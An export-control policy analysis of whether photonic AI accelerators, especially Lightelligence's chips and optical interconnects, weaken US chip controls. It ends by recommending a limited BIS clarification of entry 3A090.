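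A photonic die also needs electronics around it. In 2020 Lightelligence's chief executive, Yichen Shen, argued that photonics would let the company get the effect of 7-nanometre chips from 28-nanometre ones. This can work, but only if the slower electronics have little left to do.

CSIS estimated that matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the operations in running a neural network. Suppose it also takes 90% of the time, and that an advanced electronic chip finishes a job in 100 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if optics perform the matrix multiplication 100 times faster.

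| System | Matrix multiplication | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced electronics only | 90 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Optics with advanced electronics | 0.9 ms | 10 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Optics with electronics 5 times slower | 0.9 ms | 50 ms | 50.9 ms |
| Optics with electronics 10 times slower | 0.9 ms | 100 ms | 100.9 ms |

The advantage of the optics disappears with the slowest electronics. A designer can compensate by adding more of the older electronic circuits, but this takes more space and power.

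Memory also limits optical accelerators. With ordinary memory at 500 GB/s, reading 70 gigabytes of weights for each token takes 140 milliseconds, however fast the optics are, compared with about 21 milliseconds on an H100. An optical accelerator for generating text would therefore need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States controls separately.

Memory matters less in prefill, where the same 140 milliseconds of loading can serve a prompt of thousands of tokens. A Chinese optical accelerator with ordinary memory would be most useful for prefill.

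US controls can disrupt a company even when its photonic chips need no advanced process, as happened to Lightelligence. The foundry it had relied on completed its last trial production for PACE 2 in June 2024. After new US rules in late 2024 and problems with PACE 2 wafer shipments, the company moved later projects to foundries in mainland China. It reported no serious harm to its operations, but warned investors that further restrictions could force it to test and qualify its designs again at other factories.

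The company also depends on chip-design software from suppliers in China, Ireland and the United States. Its licences ran until late 2026 or early 2027, and it planned to renew them for several years. Losing access to the American software could delay new chips even if every factory it used were Chinese.

The second step is thus mostly right about photonic dies but much weaker for complete systems.

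### Exporting an American chip and building a Chinese one

People often confuse two questions in the third step of the argument: whether a company may send an American optical chip to China without a licence, and whether a Chinese company can build its own.

3A090 probably doesn't cover an optical die shipped alone. It may cover a package that combines optics with digital electronics, depending on how one reads the entry's term "digital processing unit". Few American products are powerful enough for this to matter yet. Lightmatter treats its photonic processor as research, and Neurophos expects to sell commercial systems in 2028.

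The wording of 3A090 matters much less to the second question, because a US export rule does not stop a sale within China unless the product is subject to US jurisdiction. Suppose a Chinese company designs an optical package that is not subject to US jurisdiction and has a TPP of 6,000, all from optical operations. Even if BIS reworded 3A090 so that these operations clearly counted, the rule would not stop a factory in Wuxi from supplying the package to a customer in Shanghai.

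| Where the package is made | Effect of the new wording |
|---|---|
| United States | The exporter needs a licence to send it to China |
| Another country, with US equipment or software | The maker may need a licence under the foreign direct product rule |
| China, with US equipment or software | US jurisdiction is possible but hard to enforce |
| China, without US technology | None |

Controls on factory equipment, foundry services, memory and design software matter more for what China can build. They would still apply if BIS left the wording of 3A090 unchanged.

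Lightelligence stated in its prospectus, on the advice of the law firm Hogan Lovells, that its current activities, products and materials require no US export licence. It classified its chips as 3A991, 4A994 and EAR99, the last of which covers items that are subject to the US regulations but have no entry of their own on the Control List.

This is not evidence of a gap in 3A090, since PACE 2 would be far below the thresholds even if all its optical operations counted. Low chip performance is also why US investors may buy into Lightelligence. Separate Treasury Department rules require them to report certain investments in Chinese chip designers and bar them from investing if the chips exceed set performance limits. Lightelligence's lawyers concluded that its chips do not reach those limits. Purchases of its publicly traded shares are generally exempt even from reporting.

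### Policy interest in China

Several prominent people in China have described photonics as a way past the controls. Chen said it could let China "change lanes and overtake", and that photonic chips would have more than 1,000 times the capacity of current silicon chips. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, predicted that photonic chips would make electronic ones obsolete, and said the United States was therefore "shooting themselves in the foot" with its restrictions.

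CSIS, which collected these statements, doubted that photonic chips would replace electronic ones soon. It also noted that Gong Qihuang, an optical physicist, addressed a Politburo study session on scientific self-reliance in February 2023. Reynolds called this evidence highly circumstantial, and no public summary of the session appeared.

Neither economist makes industrial policy, so official plans and spending are better evidence. China's industry ministry published a roadmap for optoelectronic devices in 2017, before the chip controls, and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 called for national laboratories in photonics and other fields. Lightelligence received 191.7 million yuan in government grants in 2025, almost twice its revenue and up from 13.9 million yuan in 2023.

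On 11 June 2026 the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with Lightelligence as the university's partner. The laboratory's researchers will work on chip designs, optical components and algorithms. Shanghai officials said they had coordinated funding from several science programmes, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026).

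The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing an important route to more computing power but acknowledged "fundamental scientific challenges" and a lack of mature software and algorithms for the hardware. His caution is more informative than the economists' enthusiasm, because he works on the technology and has an interest in promoting it.

Chinese policy interest in photonic computing is growing, but it predates the controls. It could also be a long-term bet on a technology that might not work for large models.

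### Lightelligence's listing and what it sells

Lightelligence listed its shares in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026. They closed 383% above the offer price, which valued the company at about HK$81.5 billion (Li, 2026, *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut*). The listing raised HK$2.38 billion after costs. The company planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on research over five years, split equally between interconnects and computing.

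Lightelligence's sales are much less evenly divided, and its accounts show that most come from the interconnect business. Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) also identifies the company by that business.

| Period | Interconnect revenue, million yuan | Computing revenue, million yuan | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
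| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

The company's computing revenue in 2023 came mostly from development services. In 2025 more than half came from one order, a server cluster of PACE 2 cards for a customer in blockchain research. That order was also the only optical computing sale the company classed as AI infrastructure.

Customers' planned purchases are weighted even more towards interconnects. In its prospectus, Lightelligence listed framework agreements and letters of intent, some of them non-binding, worth 445 million yuan for 2026 and 2027. Optical computing accounted for 20 million yuan of this, or about 4%.

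The company is also cautious about optical computing, which it expects to coexist with electronic computing on a large scale only after about 2035. Its industry consultant, Frost & Sullivan, estimated that optical chips made up less than 0.5% of China's chips for running AI models in 2025, and projected 20% by 2040. For 2031, it forecast a Chinese market of 270.4 billion yuan for the links that join processors into large clusters, and 2.5 billion yuan for optical computing. These modest forecasts for computing are somewhat credible because a company raising money has good reason to be optimistic about its products.

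### How much force the controls lose

Photonic computing has not noticeably weakened the chip controls so far. Lightelligence designs its computing cards to work beside GPUs, which still handle general computing, control and the functions between matrix multiplications. A Chinese data centre that installed the cards would therefore still need GPUs or similar processors, and the controls limit its access to the best of them.

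Optical interconnects probably do more than photonic matrix multipliers to offset the controls at present. In July 2026 Lightelligence announced that its optical switching system, LightSphere X, connected a cluster of several thousand GPUs. According to the company's prospectus, the system raises the share of the processors' peak speed that a model uses by more than 50%.

If 2,000 GPUs work at 30% of their peak and better optical links raise this to 45%, the cluster does as much as 3,000 GPUs would at 30%. Few clusters will gain that much, and the links don't add processors. But customers can buy optical links now, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 relies on them. In its August results, Shanghai Xizhi Technology argued that China's difficulties with advanced chips would make the country's data centres adopt optical links faster.

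The argument that photonic computing weakens the chip controls is stronger over the longer term. CSIS described useful optical computing as possibly "years, if not decades away", but also warned against assuming that a lack of advanced factory equipment would limit China permanently. If PACE 3 or a later chip ran large models well with 28-nanometre electronics, controls on advanced manufacturing would restrict that work less. The controls on memory would then matter more, and training would probably still depend on GPUs.

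### Clarifying the entry now or waiting

The argument for clarifying 3A090 now is that companies settle the basic design of a chip years before they sell it, and the first optical products that might exceed the thresholds are due in the next few years. If the entry stays ambiguous, a designer can build a powerful package that falls outside the controls on a narrow reading, much as Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall outside the interconnect test. BIS took a year to close that gap.

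Few companies would lose sales if the entry's wording changed today. Under the current wording, a cautious exporter applies for a licence and may lose the order to a competitor who reads the entry narrowly. Companies can raise the problem during the open comment period on the November rule.

One reason to wait before writing a rule is that no optical accelerator on general sale is known to rival a controlled GPU on large models, so a rule written now might fit the eventual products badly. To cover analog operations, regulators would have to decide how to count them and what bit length to use. A careless definition could cover camera sensors or network switches but miss designs not yet invented.

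New restrictions could also hurt American startups before they are established and give Chinese customers another reason to support domestic suppliers. CSIS has similarly argued that the existing controls might lead China to invest more in emerging technologies. If a dangerous product appeared, the U.S. government could restrict it quickly by writing to its maker, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

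These are good reasons not to write a complete set of rules for optical computing yet, but weaker reasons not to issue a limited clarification. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and other designers learn little from it. BIS could state that an analog unit's multiply-accumulate operations count when the unit shares an integrated circuit with a digital processing unit, and apply the old factor of 8 to those operations. A decision on lenses and fixed diffractive layers could wait until someone builds a product that makes it urgent. This clarification would settle the status of American packages and some foreign-made ones, but it would do almost nothing to slow a Chinese company that used only Chinese factories and tools.
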